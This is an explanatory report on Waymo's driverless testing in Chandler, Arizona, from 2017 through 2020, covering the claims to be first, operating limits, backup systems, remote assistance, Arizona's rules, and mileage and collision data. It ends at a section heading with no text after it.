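# Waymo's first driverless testing on public roads in Chandler, Arizona, 2017

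## What did Waymo do in Chandler in 2017, and was it the first?

In October 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began running Chrysler Pacifica minivans with no one in the driver's seat on public roads in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix. The Associated Press dated the start to 19 October in a story published by Inquirer Technology as *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (2017). Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, announced the test on 7 November at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. "Fully self-driving cars are here," he said, according to Claims Journal (2017).

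A trip is driverless when the automated system does all the driving, the driver's seat is empty, and nobody, aboard or remote, is ready to take over. The Chandler vans met this definition, though a Waymo employee rode in the back and the vans stayed inside a geofence, a mapped boundary they were not allowed to cross. Until then, with one exception in 2015, Waymo had tested on public roads with a safety driver, a trained employee in the driver's seat who can take control at any moment. Waymo told Axios that by April 2026 it was making more than half a million trips a week without safety drivers in 11 US cities (*What Waymo's future in Austin may look like*, 2026).

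Reports from the time differ slightly on when the Chandler driving began. AP gave the date as 19 October, which agrees with the mid-October start in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*. Waymo's own post said "Starting now", and Bigelow (2017), in the *Car and Driver* article *Look, Ma, No Anything Whatsoever*, wrote that the first vans set out on the day of the speech. The better answer is 19 October, because AP gave an exact day and "Starting now" reads more like launch language than a date.

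### From Google project to Chandler

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. According to Waymo's timeline, the first goal was to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes autonomously in Toyota Priuses. On 13 December 2016 Alphabet announced that the project would become a separate business called Waymo, as KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016) reported that day. Krafcik, who had worked at Ford and Hyundai, ran the new business.

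Waymo's next vehicle was a family van, the Chrysler Pacifica hybrid. Chrysler supplied 100 of them, according to The Drive's *Waymo is already running cars with no one behind the wheel*, and Waymo added its own sensors and computers. Korosec (2017) reported in Fortune's *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* that the company had tested Pacificas in Chandler since 2016, always with a person at the wheel. In April 2017 Waymo opened its early rider program, a trial in which selected Phoenix-area residents hailed the vans with an app, rode free and gave feedback. Safety drivers sat in front on those trips too.

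Uber had run robot taxis in Pittsburgh since September 2016 and in Tempe, which borders Chandler, since February 2017. Said (2017) noted in *Look, Ma, No Driver! Waymo Robot Cars In Arizona Go Fully Autonomous* that both services kept backup drivers behind the wheel.

In the week before the Lisbon speech, Waymo took a few dozen journalists to Castle, its 91-acre private test site in central California, and gave them rides with the front seat empty. The San Francisco Chronicle's Said described the "eerie sensation" of watching a steering wheel turn by itself. If AP's date is right, vans had already been driving around Chandler with the front seat empty for more than a week.

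The first passengers on the Arizona roads were Waymo's own staff. Planetizen's *Waymo Announces Self-Driving Car Breakthrough* (2017) quotes a Forbes report that company technicians hailed the vans through an app and let the software navigate. Korosec wrote that the vans did all of the driving, including the more complicated left turns. Krafcik said that members of the early rider program would be the first outsiders to ride in them, and Waymo promised those rides within months.

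### What changes when the safety driver leaves

At the time of the announcement, Waymo counted 3.5 million autonomous miles on public roads in 20 US cities. It had also run more than 20,000 scenario tests on its private track, and its software drove 10 million miles a day in simulation. AP reported more than 5 million road miles without explaining the difference. Removing the safety driver was a different kind of step from adding to these totals, because there was no longer a safety driver in place to deal with a failure.

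In Robohub's *Waymo deploys with no human safety driver oversight* (2017), self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton wrote that trainers tell safety drivers to intervene at any sign of a problem, and that engineers then replay the moment in simulation without the intervention. If the car would have done the right thing, they don't count the intervention as required. Engineers can thus estimate how often the software needs help. But on the road the safety driver intervened each time, so the car never had to resolve the problem on its own.

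Test miles are also a slow way to prove safety. Templeton roughly estimated that human drivers in the United States have a police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, an injury crash every 1.2 million, and a fatal crash every 80 million. At those rates, average human drivers would have about seven police-reported crashes, three injury crashes and a roughly 4% chance of a fatal crash over 3.5 million miles. These numbers were too small for Waymo to measure its own injury rate on the road, let alone its death rate. Templeton concluded that Waymo had to rely on predictions, and that these had convinced Alphabet's management.

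The larger difference is in the engineering. If a sensor or computer fails with a safety driver aboard, the car raises an alarm and the driver takes over. Many research cars worked on this assumption. *PROUD* (Broggi, Cerri and colleagues, 2015), a paper on an Italian test car, states that the system could detect a failed sensor or computer and alert the driver, but would not start any emergency manoeuvre. The team had built the car as a test bed and had put no effort into making it robust to failures. A car with no one in the driver's seat cannot rely on a person to take over, so it has to detect the fault itself, keep enough steering, braking and computing power to continue briefly, and find somewhere to stop.

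Google's engineers had faced this problem two years before Chandler, when they prepared a single driverless ride in Austin, Texas. Without a driver, "you really have to have your backups," said Dmitri Dolgov, then the head of the project, in NZ Herald's *Google says it has driven more than 2 million miles*. His colleague Nathaniel Fairfield called getting the driver out of the car "a whole different beast". In early 2015 the cars were going longer and longer without human intervention, but the team still spent six months scrutinising the car's performance before letting anyone ride alone.

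Waymo said it had fitted the vans used in Chandler with backup steering, braking, computing and power. Krafcik said in Lisbon that the system ran thousands of checks on itself every second and could pull over or come to a safe stop if it found a fault. Arizona, unlike California, required no public disclosures from companies testing such cars, as Bigelow pointed out, so outsiders had little to check Waymo's claims against.

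On the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, a Level 4 system does all the driving within stated conditions and never needs a human to step in. Engineers call those conditions, such as the area, road types, speeds and weather, the operational design domain. OSNews' *Waymo's self-driving cars on public roads without a driver* quoted a press report that described the Chandler test as "full Level 4 autonomy", which fits what Waymo said it was doing. The level describes who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives.

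### How many vans ran driverless

Fortune and AP gave different impressions of the size of the test. Korosec wrote in Fortune that about 100 Pacificas were driving around Chandler without a human test driver. According to the AP story in Inquirer Technology, Waymo would not say how many minivans were taking part. AP reported that Waymo's whole autonomous fleet in Phoenix numbered 100 and that the company planned to add 500 more.

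AP's account is more credible than Fortune's because Waymo itself wrote that only "a subset of our fleet" would operate without a driver. Bigelow also reported that the vans in the Phoenix area would not all switch at once, though a spokesperson did not respond when he asked how many would run with and without safety drivers. Fortune therefore seems to have reported the size of the whole fleet as the number of driverless vans.

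The number of driverless vans on 7 November is unknown, except that it was smaller than the fleet, and it may have been very small. AP wrote that the move had started on 19 October "with an automated Chrysler Pacifica minivan". The singular could mean that there was one van on the first day, or it could be loose phrasing.

### The claim to be first

Journalists and analysts called the test a first, but their claims differed. Claims Journal called it "a first for any company". Korosec wrote that Waymo was the first company to deploy fully autonomous vehicles on public roads with no driver behind the wheel. Alan Ohnsman of Forbes, quoted by Planetizen, wrote more cautiously that Waymo appeared to be the first "to operate an autonomous fleet without safety drivers". Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, told AP that, to his knowledge, these were the first tests without a human backup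 on public roads at normal speeds.

Waymo's Chandler testing did not include the first driverless trip on a public road, and Waymo did not claim that it did. Its announcement opened with an earlier trip of its own, which Waymo called the world's first. On 20 October 2015, according to The Austin Chronicle, Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars, one day less than two years before the vans started in Chandler. Mahan, who is legally blind, had ridden in Google's cars before, in a Prius with a test driver and a police escort in 2012 and in a closed parking lot in 2014. This time he rode in everyday traffic without a driver or an escort, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016). On the way from a park to a doctor's office, the car handled four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a stroller and left turns across oncoming traffic.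 Google did not publicly disclose the ride for more than a year.

The Austin ride falls outside Abuelsamid's "normal speeds" because the car, a small Firefly prototype without steering wheel or pedals, had a top speed of 25 mph (Waymo, 2020). Bigelow also called the ride a "one-off controlled test", and in the following months Google's fleet drove another million miles with test drivers aboard. Krafcik drew the same contrast in Lisbon, saying that Chandler "wasn't just a one-time ride or a demo".

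The Austin ride is not the only one claimed as a first. On 12 July 2013 VisLab, a laboratory at the University of Parma, sent a car through the city and its surroundings on rural roads, freeways and downtown streets, all open to traffic. VisLab's *Proud Car Test 2013* presents this as the first time a car had done so "with nobody on the driver seat". There are two reasons to discount this claim. By VisLab's own account, the passenger had a brake pedal, and people in a following car could shut the vehicle down by radio. Templeton, blogging as brad (2013), in *Vislab does successful test on real streets*, also noticed that the video showed a safety driver in the seat at all times, which left him unsure how the test had been done.

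The Waymo employee in Chandler could also stop the van, but not by braking it directly, as the Parma passenger could. The employee could not steer, and had the same button as any passenger, which signaled the van to bring itself safely to a stop.

Automated shuttle buses have a stronger claim to being first, since some had carried the public without a driver for years. The clearest case is the ParkShuttle at the Rivium business park near Rotterdam. *Driverless electric vehicles at Businesspark Rivium near Rotterdam* (Boersma, Mica and colleagues, 2018) reports that its second generation had run since 2005 with no driver or steward. However, it ran in its own lane and barriers held back crossing traffic, so it did not have to share the road.

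Shuttles that did mix with other traffic had a person ready to take over. In the Greek town of Trikala, ten-seat buses began trials about three weeks before Mahan's ride. Gatopoulos (2015) reported in *Greek town glimpses mass transit future* that the buses had a top speed of 20 km/h (12.5 mph) and a purpose-built lane, and that a driver in a control centre watched each bus and could override it. *Implementing Automated Vehicles in Urban Public Transportation*, a slide deck by a project partner (Antonakopoulou, 2018), also lists an operator on board. The WEpod, a Dutch shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals, began trials on the campus roads of Wageningen in January 2016, and its owners advertised the project as the world's first pilot of a self-driving vehicle on a public highway. Its top speed was 25 km/h (about 16 mph), and it carried a steward with a joystick, according to DutchNews.nl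 (2016).

These cases were typical of Europe. *Automated buses in Europe* (Hagenzieker, Boersma and colleagues, 2021) lists 118 pilots and demonstrations, and every project except Rivium had to have a steward aboard. It also mentions two private tests without a steward, in Oslo and Salzburg. The Salzburg test took place in September 2019, almost two years after Waymo's vans set out. The inventory covers only Europe, excludes private cars and is, by its own account, incomplete. Templeton also wrote in 2017 that "a few others" besides Waymo had given short demonstrations with no safety driver, but did not name them. An earlier brief run at normal speed is therefore possible. The safest claim for Chandler is Ohnsman's, which is about a fleet in operation, provided that it refers to cars on open roads.

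## Under what conditions did the vans drive without a driver?

The vans had to stay inside their geofence, and in November 2017 Waymo would not say exactly how large it was. According to AP's story in Inquirer Technology, driverless testing would begin in a small area, later expand to parts of five cities covering 100 square miles, and eventually reach the whole Phoenix area, which AP put at 600 square miles. Waymo gave no figure in its announcement and promised only to cover, over time, a region larger than Greater London.

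Later figures suggest that the driverless zone stayed well below 100 square miles for more than two years. In late 2018 The Information reported that Waymo was testing its most advanced vans in only about 60 square miles, or roughly 5% of the Phoenix metropolitan area. The square miles are the safer figure, because the percentage implies a metropolitan area twice the size of AP's. In February 2020 Axios' *Waymo's driverless milestone marks the start of AV race* reported that driverless rides were limited to about half of Waymo's usual 100 square miles. Nobody published a comparable figure for October 2017, but if the zone grew as AP described, it began at less than 60 square miles.

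### Maps, roads and weather

The route-planning software enforced the geofence. Waymo (2017) wrote in its *Safety Report* that October that passengers could not choose a destination outside the approved area and that the software would not create a route that left it.

Waymo had mapped the whole area inside the boundary. Test vehicles had driven the streets and recorded them in three dimensions, including curbs, lane markers, crosswalks and traffic lights. A van worked out its position by matching its sensor readings against the stored map instead of relying on GPS. Because the map already held the fixed parts of the street, the software could focus on other road users, and a mismatch between map and sensors meant the road had changed. Waymo had to map and test new streets before it could add them to the area.

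Chandler was an easy place to start. Its main roads are mostly wide and straight and cross at right angles, so a van repeatedly encounters the same few kinds of junction. Discover's *Waymo reveals every collision involving its self-driving cars in Phoenix* describes Phoenix as a sprawling city designed largely for car users, and predicts that Rome, London or Mumbai would be far harder.

The weather also helped. Sam Abuelsamid, the Navigant analyst, told AP that Waymo had picked Phoenix because it has no snow and little rain, and that the company knew its system was not ready for bad weather. Waymo's *Safety Report*, however, describes vehicles designed to drive in light to moderate rain, by day and by night, though a company may let a vehicle drive alone only in a narrower range of conditions than it was designed for.

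*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020), a paper by Waymo staff, is the best source for those narrower limits. According to the paper, the driverless vans in the Phoenix area used roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. They ran at all hours, but not in heavy rain, dust storms or other bad weather. These limits applied in 2019 and 2020, and the ones in 2017 may have been tighter. In the week of the Axios reporter's ride, the threat of flash floods had stopped driverless operation for several days.

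Waymo's *Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018), the company's application to test in California, lists a wider range of conditions, including freeways, speed limits up to 65 mph, light rain and fog. Waymo added that it might restrict some or all of its vehicles to slower roads, certain hours or dry weather. These were plans for another state, so they don't show what the vans did in Chandler.

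### Who was aboard

The Waymo employee who, according to AP, rode in the back seat had only the passengers' stop button. According to the *Safety Report*, pressing "Pull Over" made the van search for the nearest place where it could safely stop and let the rider out.

Where the employee sat is less certain than AP's account suggests. The Information wrote that for about a year, until Waymo put safety drivers back behind the wheel in late 2018, these employees "generally sat in the passenger or back seat". In an emergency, an employee might be able to grab the steering wheel from the front passenger seat, but not from the back.

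It is also unclear when a van first drove on public roads with nobody aboard. The word "generally" allows for such trips before late 2018, and Waymo had prepared for them by testing the vans without a person inside on private tracks, in laboratories and in simulation. By February 2020 a passenger could ride without staff, as the Axios reporter did. But in November 2017 Waymo promised only that nobody would be in the driver's seat, not that the vans would be empty.

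### What replaced the driver

In 2012, Waymo tested a system that drove on the freeway but needed a person to take over at a moment's notice. The people in the test trusted the system too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take control safely. Waymo called this the "handoff problem" and gave it as part of the reason for building a vehicle that never hands control to a person.

Backup systems, which Waymo mentioned in its announcement, took the place of a person in the vans. A second computer ran in the background throughout each trip to stop the van safely, rather than finish the trip, if the main one failed. The steering had a duplicate motor system with its own controller and power supply, and either of the two braking systems could stop the van. Separate collision-avoidance systems monitored the road immediately ahead and behind, and could brake if the main system missed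 something. Two sets of motion sensors tracked the van's movement and were checked against each other.

A fault, a collision or a sudden change in conditions, such as a snowstorm, could make the software end the trip by bringing the van to a reasonably safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. How the van stopped depended on the type of road, the traffic and the severity of the failure. Stopping in a lane on a busy road is itself a risk, and years later Waymo built a remote tool to deal with it.

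### How Waymo tested the vans beforehand

Waymo submitted its *Safety Report* to the US Department of Transportation on 12 October 2017, a week before the date AP gives for the first driverless van. Much of the report is about the testing that Waymo believed justified removing the safety driver.

For example, Waymo's engineers built a virtual copy of a junction in Mesa, next to Chandler, where a flashing yellow arrow lets drivers turn left once they find a gap in oncoming traffic. The copy had the same dimensions, lanes and signals, and the software practised the turn there thousands of times. The engineers then varied the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, and added pedestrians and motorcyclists. This taught the software to inch forward and slot in behind the oncoming traffic. Afterwards the engineers checked the result on the test track and on real roads.

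Waymo tested new software in similar stages, first in simulation, then in a few vehicles on the track, then on a set route on public roads, and finally in the whole fleet. At the Castle test site, staff jumped out of canvas bags and portable toilets beside the road, lay on skateboards, and threw stacks of paper in front of the sensors. In Chandler, the police and fire departments drove emergency vehicles around the vans so that Waymo could record how the emergency vehicles looked and sounded.

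Some of the numbers are less precise than they seem. The 20,000 scenario tests in Waymo's announcement may be the same 20,000 scenarios that, according to the *Safety Report*, the company had developed at the track for its simulator. A bigger weakness is that the *Safety Report* describes the kinds of test in far more detail than how the vans performed in them. For example, it reports that Waymo practised many variations of left turns, but not how often the software still got one wrong.

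### The people who answered the van's questions

AP reported at the time of the announcement that Waymo also had an operations team to answer questions from the vans' computers, but that the vans would make the driving decisions. *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix*, a Waymo blog post about its operations centre in Chandler, gives a blocked road as an example of when a van might need help.

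When a van detects that the road ahead is closed, it may stop and send a request to fleet response, the remote team that handles such questions, to confirm the closure. Once a team member has checked and confirmed it, the van's software plans and drives another route to the destination, and the team passes the information on so that other vans avoid the street. This request was not always necessary, since the *Safety Report* describes a van that finds a junction closed, re-routes itself and alerts the operations centre.

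Rider support was a separate team that talked to passengers. A rider could press a button to ask how to play music or change the destination, or to get help in an emergency. Waymo's California application lists three weeks of training for fleet response and two for rider support. Its training records begin in June 2017, four months before the driverless vans started driving.

Neither team drove the vans. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes over a data link, much as the driver in the Trikala control centre could override the Greek buses. California's rules allowed this, but Waymo wrote in its application that it had no remote-driving function and did not plan to add one. Two years later, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) stated that Waymo still did not drive its vehicles remotely.

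### Is a van that can ask for help driverless?

The strongest evidence on whether staff drove the vehicles remotely comes from 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. In a reply of 17 February, Waymo wrote that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). About half of the agents were in the Philippines. The vehicles drove more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that an agent was on duty, which is too far for the agents to have driven them by remote control.

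Waymo also said that agents usually answer within seconds, that the car keeps control in the meantime, and that its software can reject the advice. It said the car resolves most questions before an agent replies and, if the connection fails, can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. According to Waymo, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025, including whether the agents' work counted as assistance or remote driving, and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's recommended practice.

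Senator Edward J. Markey's staff argued in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that if the cars need help often, they still rely heavily on people, whatever the companies call it. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars requested help. Waymo treated the rate as a trade secret and wrote that it had fallen over time. Without the rate, outsiders cannot tell whether a typical trip involves no requests or several.

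In Austin on 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the agent, who was in Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash. The software did all of the driving and could reject bad advice, but it still abandoned a correct decision because of the agent's mistake.

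The rule that remote staff never move a car has one small exception. Waymo told Markey that specially trained agents in the United States could prompt a car stranded on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo had used this tool only in training, but it is closer to remote driving than anything in the company's 2018 application.

It is still correct to call the Chandler vans driverless, because confirming that a road is closed is not driving. SAE also treats vehicles that receive such help as driverless, defining remote assistance as information or advice given to a vehicle "in driverless operation". A van that stops safely when nobody answers its request for help is driverless, even though it may need an answer to finish the trip.

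The 2026 figures cannot show how much help the vans needed in 2017. With so few vans on the road, Waymo could have had a person watching each one. Waymo wrote in its 2018 application that fleet response specialists "continuously monitor" the fleet, but in *Advice, not control* (2026) it denied that remote staff do so. Waymo may have changed its practice, or it may have used "monitor" in 2018 to mean tracking each van's status, which California required it to explain.

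### What Arizona allowed

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had opened the state's roads to self-driving cars with an executive order in August 2015. The order's wording seems hard to reconcile with an empty driver's seat. Lawyers at Snell & Wilmer summarised one of its requirements as "having a licensed driver in the car", and the US Department of Energy's summary, *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, states that a licensed person must monitor and operate the vehicle.

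The text that Snell & Wilmer quoted is narrower than either summary. It required the people operating the vehicles to have a licence, and an operator to be able to "direct the vehicle's movement if assistance is required", but it did not require that person to sit in the driver's seat. These clauses also covered only "such pilot programs", and the Department of Energy's summary mentions pilot programmes as something universities were encouraged to set up. The rules therefore probably did not bind a company testing its own vans. If they did, Waymo would have had to argue that a stop button and remote advice were enough to direct a van's movement.

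The state required little else. The Arizona Daily Star said the 2015 policy allowed testing with "minimal state oversight", and reported that Uber had moved cars to Arizona after rejecting California's demand for special licences. The lack of public reporting drew criticism.

California was much stricter than Arizona and did not open its roads to driverless testing until 2018. Waymo avoided the requirements in California's application form by starting in Chandler. A company needed a permit, $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, a plan for dealing with the police, and a two-way link to each vehicle. It had to notify local authorities in writing before testing, report collisions within 10 days, and report every year on each time the automated system had disengaged, and it could not charge passengers.

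On 1 March 2018 Ducey replaced the 2015 order. Randazzo (2018) wrote in *Self-driving cars allowed on Arizona roads without human behind the wheel* that the new order "makes it clear" that self-driving cars need no one behind the wheel if they follow traffic law. By then Waymo's vans had been driving with no one behind the wheel for more than four months.

The new order also required a company to state in writing, before running a vehicle with no person in it, that the vehicle met the requirements, including that it would reach a safe state if its automated system failed. Companies that had already started had 60 days to comply, according to the Phoenix New Times, and those that did would count as licensed to operate the vehicles. Police could cite the company itself for a traffic offence. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the order into state law, according to the Arizona Department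 of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

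## How much driverless driving followed between 2017 and 2020?

Waymo did very little driverless driving at first. By the end of September 2020, almost three years after driverless testing began in Chandler, it had driven 74,000 driverless miles across all locations, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. At most about 9,000 of those miles were driven in the first 14 months. By comparison, Schwall and colleagues reported that Waymo's vans drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers in 2019 alone.

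### Early riders and the crash in Tempe

On 13 March 2018, twelve days after Governor Ducey's new order, Krafcik showed a video at the South by Southwest conference in Austin of early riders in vans with no one at the wheel. *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now* (Korosec, 2018) described the driverless part of the program as small. In Phoenix New Times' *Waymo Ramping Up Fully Driverless Operations in Phoenix Area*, a Waymo spokesperson later dated the first such rides to 2017. March 2018 is the safer date because the spokesperson was speaking almost two years afterwards, while the video was shown at the time.

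Five days after Krafcik's talk, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was imminent, and relied on the safety driver to act instead. The safety driver was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

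The NTSB gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. It also called the long lapse of attention a typical effect of "automation complacency", which Waymo had seen in its own freeway test in 2012. The crash supported Waymo's view that a person who only watches is a weak safeguard, but it did not justify removing that person from a car whose software could not recognise a pedestrian.

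The crash also made any later mistake more damaging for every company. Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's project in its early years, wrote in Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018) that the crash had used up the public's normal tolerance for errors. He thought Waymo had to avoid any error, especially in Phoenix.

### Trouble with left turns

In August 2018, The Information reported that the vans had trouble crossing the T-junction closest to Waymo's base in Chandler. Lisa Hargis, who worked nearby, said she had nearly hit a van that stopped abruptly while turning right, leaving her stranded halfway through her left turn.

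The article drew on five unnamed people with direct knowledge of the problems, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have Trouble With Basic Driving Tasks* (2018). They said the vans struggled with many unprotected left turns, which cross oncoming traffic and which Waymo's engineers had practised on their virtual Mesa junction. The vans also had difficulty merging into heavy traffic, especially on highways, and sometimes misinterpreted the lights that control how fast cars join a freeway. At stop signs, they waited for at least three seconds.

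Waymo replied that its vehicles were continually learning and that its testing would let it expand driverless driving safely. It also told Jalopnik that unprotected left turns are inherently dangerous and that UPS advises its drivers against them. The danger explains why a van might be cautious, but in these replies Waymo did not deny that its vans had difficulty with the turns.

The freeway problems are weak evidence about the driverless vans if those vans kept to slower roads, as they did in 2019 and 2020. The left turns matter more, because they are common on Chandler's streets. In Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018), Templeton argued that the sensors were not the cause, since the van's long-range lidar, a laser sensor, could detect oncoming cars 200 metres away or more. He thought the software was too cautious. Making it less cautious would annoy fewer people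 but raise the risk of a crash. He also wrote that operation without a safety driver was "still very rare, and on limited streets".

### The safety drivers return

Waymo had promised the public a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. A few weeks before that deadline, The Information reported that Waymo had put safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced vans in the previous month or so because of safety concerns.

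Waymo One opened in December 2018 with safety drivers. Waymo offered it first to hundreds of its early riders and wrote that it expected driverless rides to "gradually come" to the service (Waymo, 2018). Prices were similar to Uber's or Lyft's, and customers could talk publicly about their trips, unlike in the early rider program. A Phoenix New Times reporter watched eight vans pull up at the Chandler depot in about half an hour, and all eight had drivers (*Drivers Needed*, 2018).

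Waymo told the newspaper that a key reason for keeping the drivers was its riders' comfort and convenience. The vans could still take too long to merge, for example, or slow down for something harmless on the pavement. Comfort is unlikely to be the main reason, because Waymo's staff had already been riding in the most advanced vans. Moving them into the driver's seat did little to reassure passengers but let the staff steer and brake. The Information's explanation fits better, and Templeton's point about public tolerance may explain why Waymo became more careful that year.

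### Who got a driverless ride

By May 2019 Waymo One had 1,000 customers. For *Waymo, Alphabet's Self-Driving Taxi Service, Takes the Slow Lane to Customer Acquisition*, Boudway (2019) interviewed a customer Waymo had put forward, a Chandler resident who had been riding since the previous August. She had taken about 15 trips, all with someone in the driver's seat.

Driverless rides became more regular later that year. In October Waymo emailed riders that a van with no one at the wheel might soon pick them up, and Krafcik then confirmed to reporters that "rider only" trips had begun, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo is now running autonomous car trips without backup drivers*. Waymo's spokesperson told Phoenix New Times that early riders had already been taking such trips and that the email meant they were now more likely to get one. The company would not say how many trips it had run. A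 Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*, puts the start in the summer of 2019, which probably refers to this more regular service, not the first rides.

Accounts differ on whether paying Waymo One customers also got driverless rides. Digital Trends wrote that riders using Waymo's "robo-taxi service" were taking driverless rides. Engadget's *Waymo is close to offering autonomous rides with no backup driver* (2019) reported that the email had gone to early riders, but that Reddit commenters said other customers had received it too. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes the driverless rides of early 2020 as part of "our Waymo One service".

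The more specific evidence indicates that paying Waymo One customers did not get driverless rides. In December 2019, Waymo said that its driverless operations were part of its early rider program and that it planned to offer them to more riders in 2020 (Waymo, 2019). Two months later, Axios reported that only about 400 early riders, who had signed non-disclosure agreements, could request a driverless van, while some 1,100 paying Waymo One customers always got a safety driver. Waymo described the same division in its October 2020 announcement.

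Part of the confusion comes from the name "Waymo One", which could mean the paid service or everyone who used the app. Transport Topics counted about 1,500 people using the Waymo One app before the pandemic, which is the sum of the two groups in Axios' report. It remains unexplained why Waymo's announcement mentions a year of "paid" driverless rides when Axios described them as free.

In March 2020 Waymo paused its passenger trips because of the pandemic, though Transport Topics reported that trips without safety drivers continued. On 8 October it opened the driverless service to all existing Waymo One customers, in about half the area it had covered before, and promised to admit new customers within weeks. Riders could bring friends and post about their trips. Krafcik said every ride would be driverless for the next several weeks, with a fleet of more than 300 vans available.

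### Counting the miles

Waymo published two papers that October. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* gives 74,000 driverless miles in all places up to September 2020, and Schwall and colleagues give 65,000 for the Phoenix area from January 2019 to the same month. The difference gives an estimate of 9,000 driverless miles between the Chandler announcement and January 2019, or between 8,000 and 10,000 if Waymo rounded both totals to the nearest thousand.

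This is an upper limit for Chandler, because the 74,000 miles also include the Austin ride in 2015 and any driverless driving outside Phoenix. Over the 439 days from 19 October 2017 to the end of 2018, the vans averaged at most about 20 driverless miles a day. In mid-2018, Waymo wrote that its whole US fleet was driving more than 24,000 miles a day, so at that rate at most about one mile in 1,200 was driverless.

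The estimate depends on which trips Waymo counted. Waymo may have left out any trips on which it expected an employee in the front passenger seat to take over in an emergency. If so, vans with an empty driver's seat may have covered more than 9,000 miles.

Even so, 20 miles a day is hard to reconcile with Korosec's report that Waymo sent "dozens of empty self-driving minivans" onto the streets in November 2017. Two dozen vans sharing that distance would have driven less than a mile each. Krafcik later described a much slower start, telling reporters in October 2020 that it had taken "two years to get three cars up and running at the same time" without drivers in Phoenix, and another year to reach a hundred (Transport Topics). If those two years began in October 2017, Waymo reached three vans at once around autumn 2019, when the rider-only trips became more regular.

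The 65,000 driverless miles after 2018 average about 100 a day, five times the earlier rate but far below the roughly 16,700 miles a day that vans with safety drivers covered in 2019. In early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in the Phoenix area, and 5% to 10% of them were driverless. That is 50 to 200 driverless rides a week, or roughly 7 to 29 a day. If a typical ride was about four miles, like the one Boudway took to a shopping mall, passengers travelled about 30 to 115 driverless miles a day, a range that includes the average of about 100.

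### Actual and simulated collisions

Schwall and colleagues listed every contact between a van and anything else during the 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and the 65,000 miles without them. The list includes a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary van.

To include collisions that safety drivers had prevented, Waymo simulated the seconds after each disengagement, when the safety driver took over. Templeton had described this kind of replay in 2017. Engineers gave the software the van's recorded position, speed and sensor readings and let it continue driving in simulation. They used the version that had been running in the van that day, since a newer one might already have learned from the event. Then they checked whether the van's simulated path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.

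An overlap in the simulation did not always mean there would have been a crash. Suppose a van starts to slow for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going. The car behind never needs to brake. But in the simulation, the van slows down while the car behind follows its recorded path and runs into it. Waymo therefore used a second model, fitted to data from real collisions and near-collisions, to predict how the other driver would have braked or swerved. More than 99.9% of disengagements ended without any simulated contact.

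The paper counts 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 in simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Two of the 29 also involved real contact, but it counts them as simulated because the simulated outcome was worse. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, three in reality and five in simulation. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

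Only one collision happened in driverless operation. In September 2020, another vehicle rear-ended a van that was gradually slowing down, and the other vehicle's airbag went off. Waymo extended the driverless data to the end of that month to include this collision.

In nearly all of the 47 cases, according to the paper, another road user broke a traffic rule or made another mistake. None of the vans left the road or hit a fixed object, which is good evidence that the software could follow a street reliably. Such crashes, together with rollovers, account for 27% of fatal collisions on comparable US roads.

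Legal fault is a less useful measure of how well a van fits into traffic. In four of the real collisions, another vehicle rear-ended a van that had stopped or almost stopped at a right turn for crossing traffic. The speeds were below 6 mph, but the pattern resembles the abrupt stop that Hargis had complained about two years earlier. In the blog post *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, Templeton asks whether the vans' unusual caution made human drivers more likely to make mistakes, even where those drivers were at fault.

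The simulated results also depend on Waymo's own models, which outsiders could not inspect. The paper acknowledges that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some disengagements without simulated contact might have ended in a real crash if, for instance, the other driver had been distracted.

### What 65,000 miles can prove

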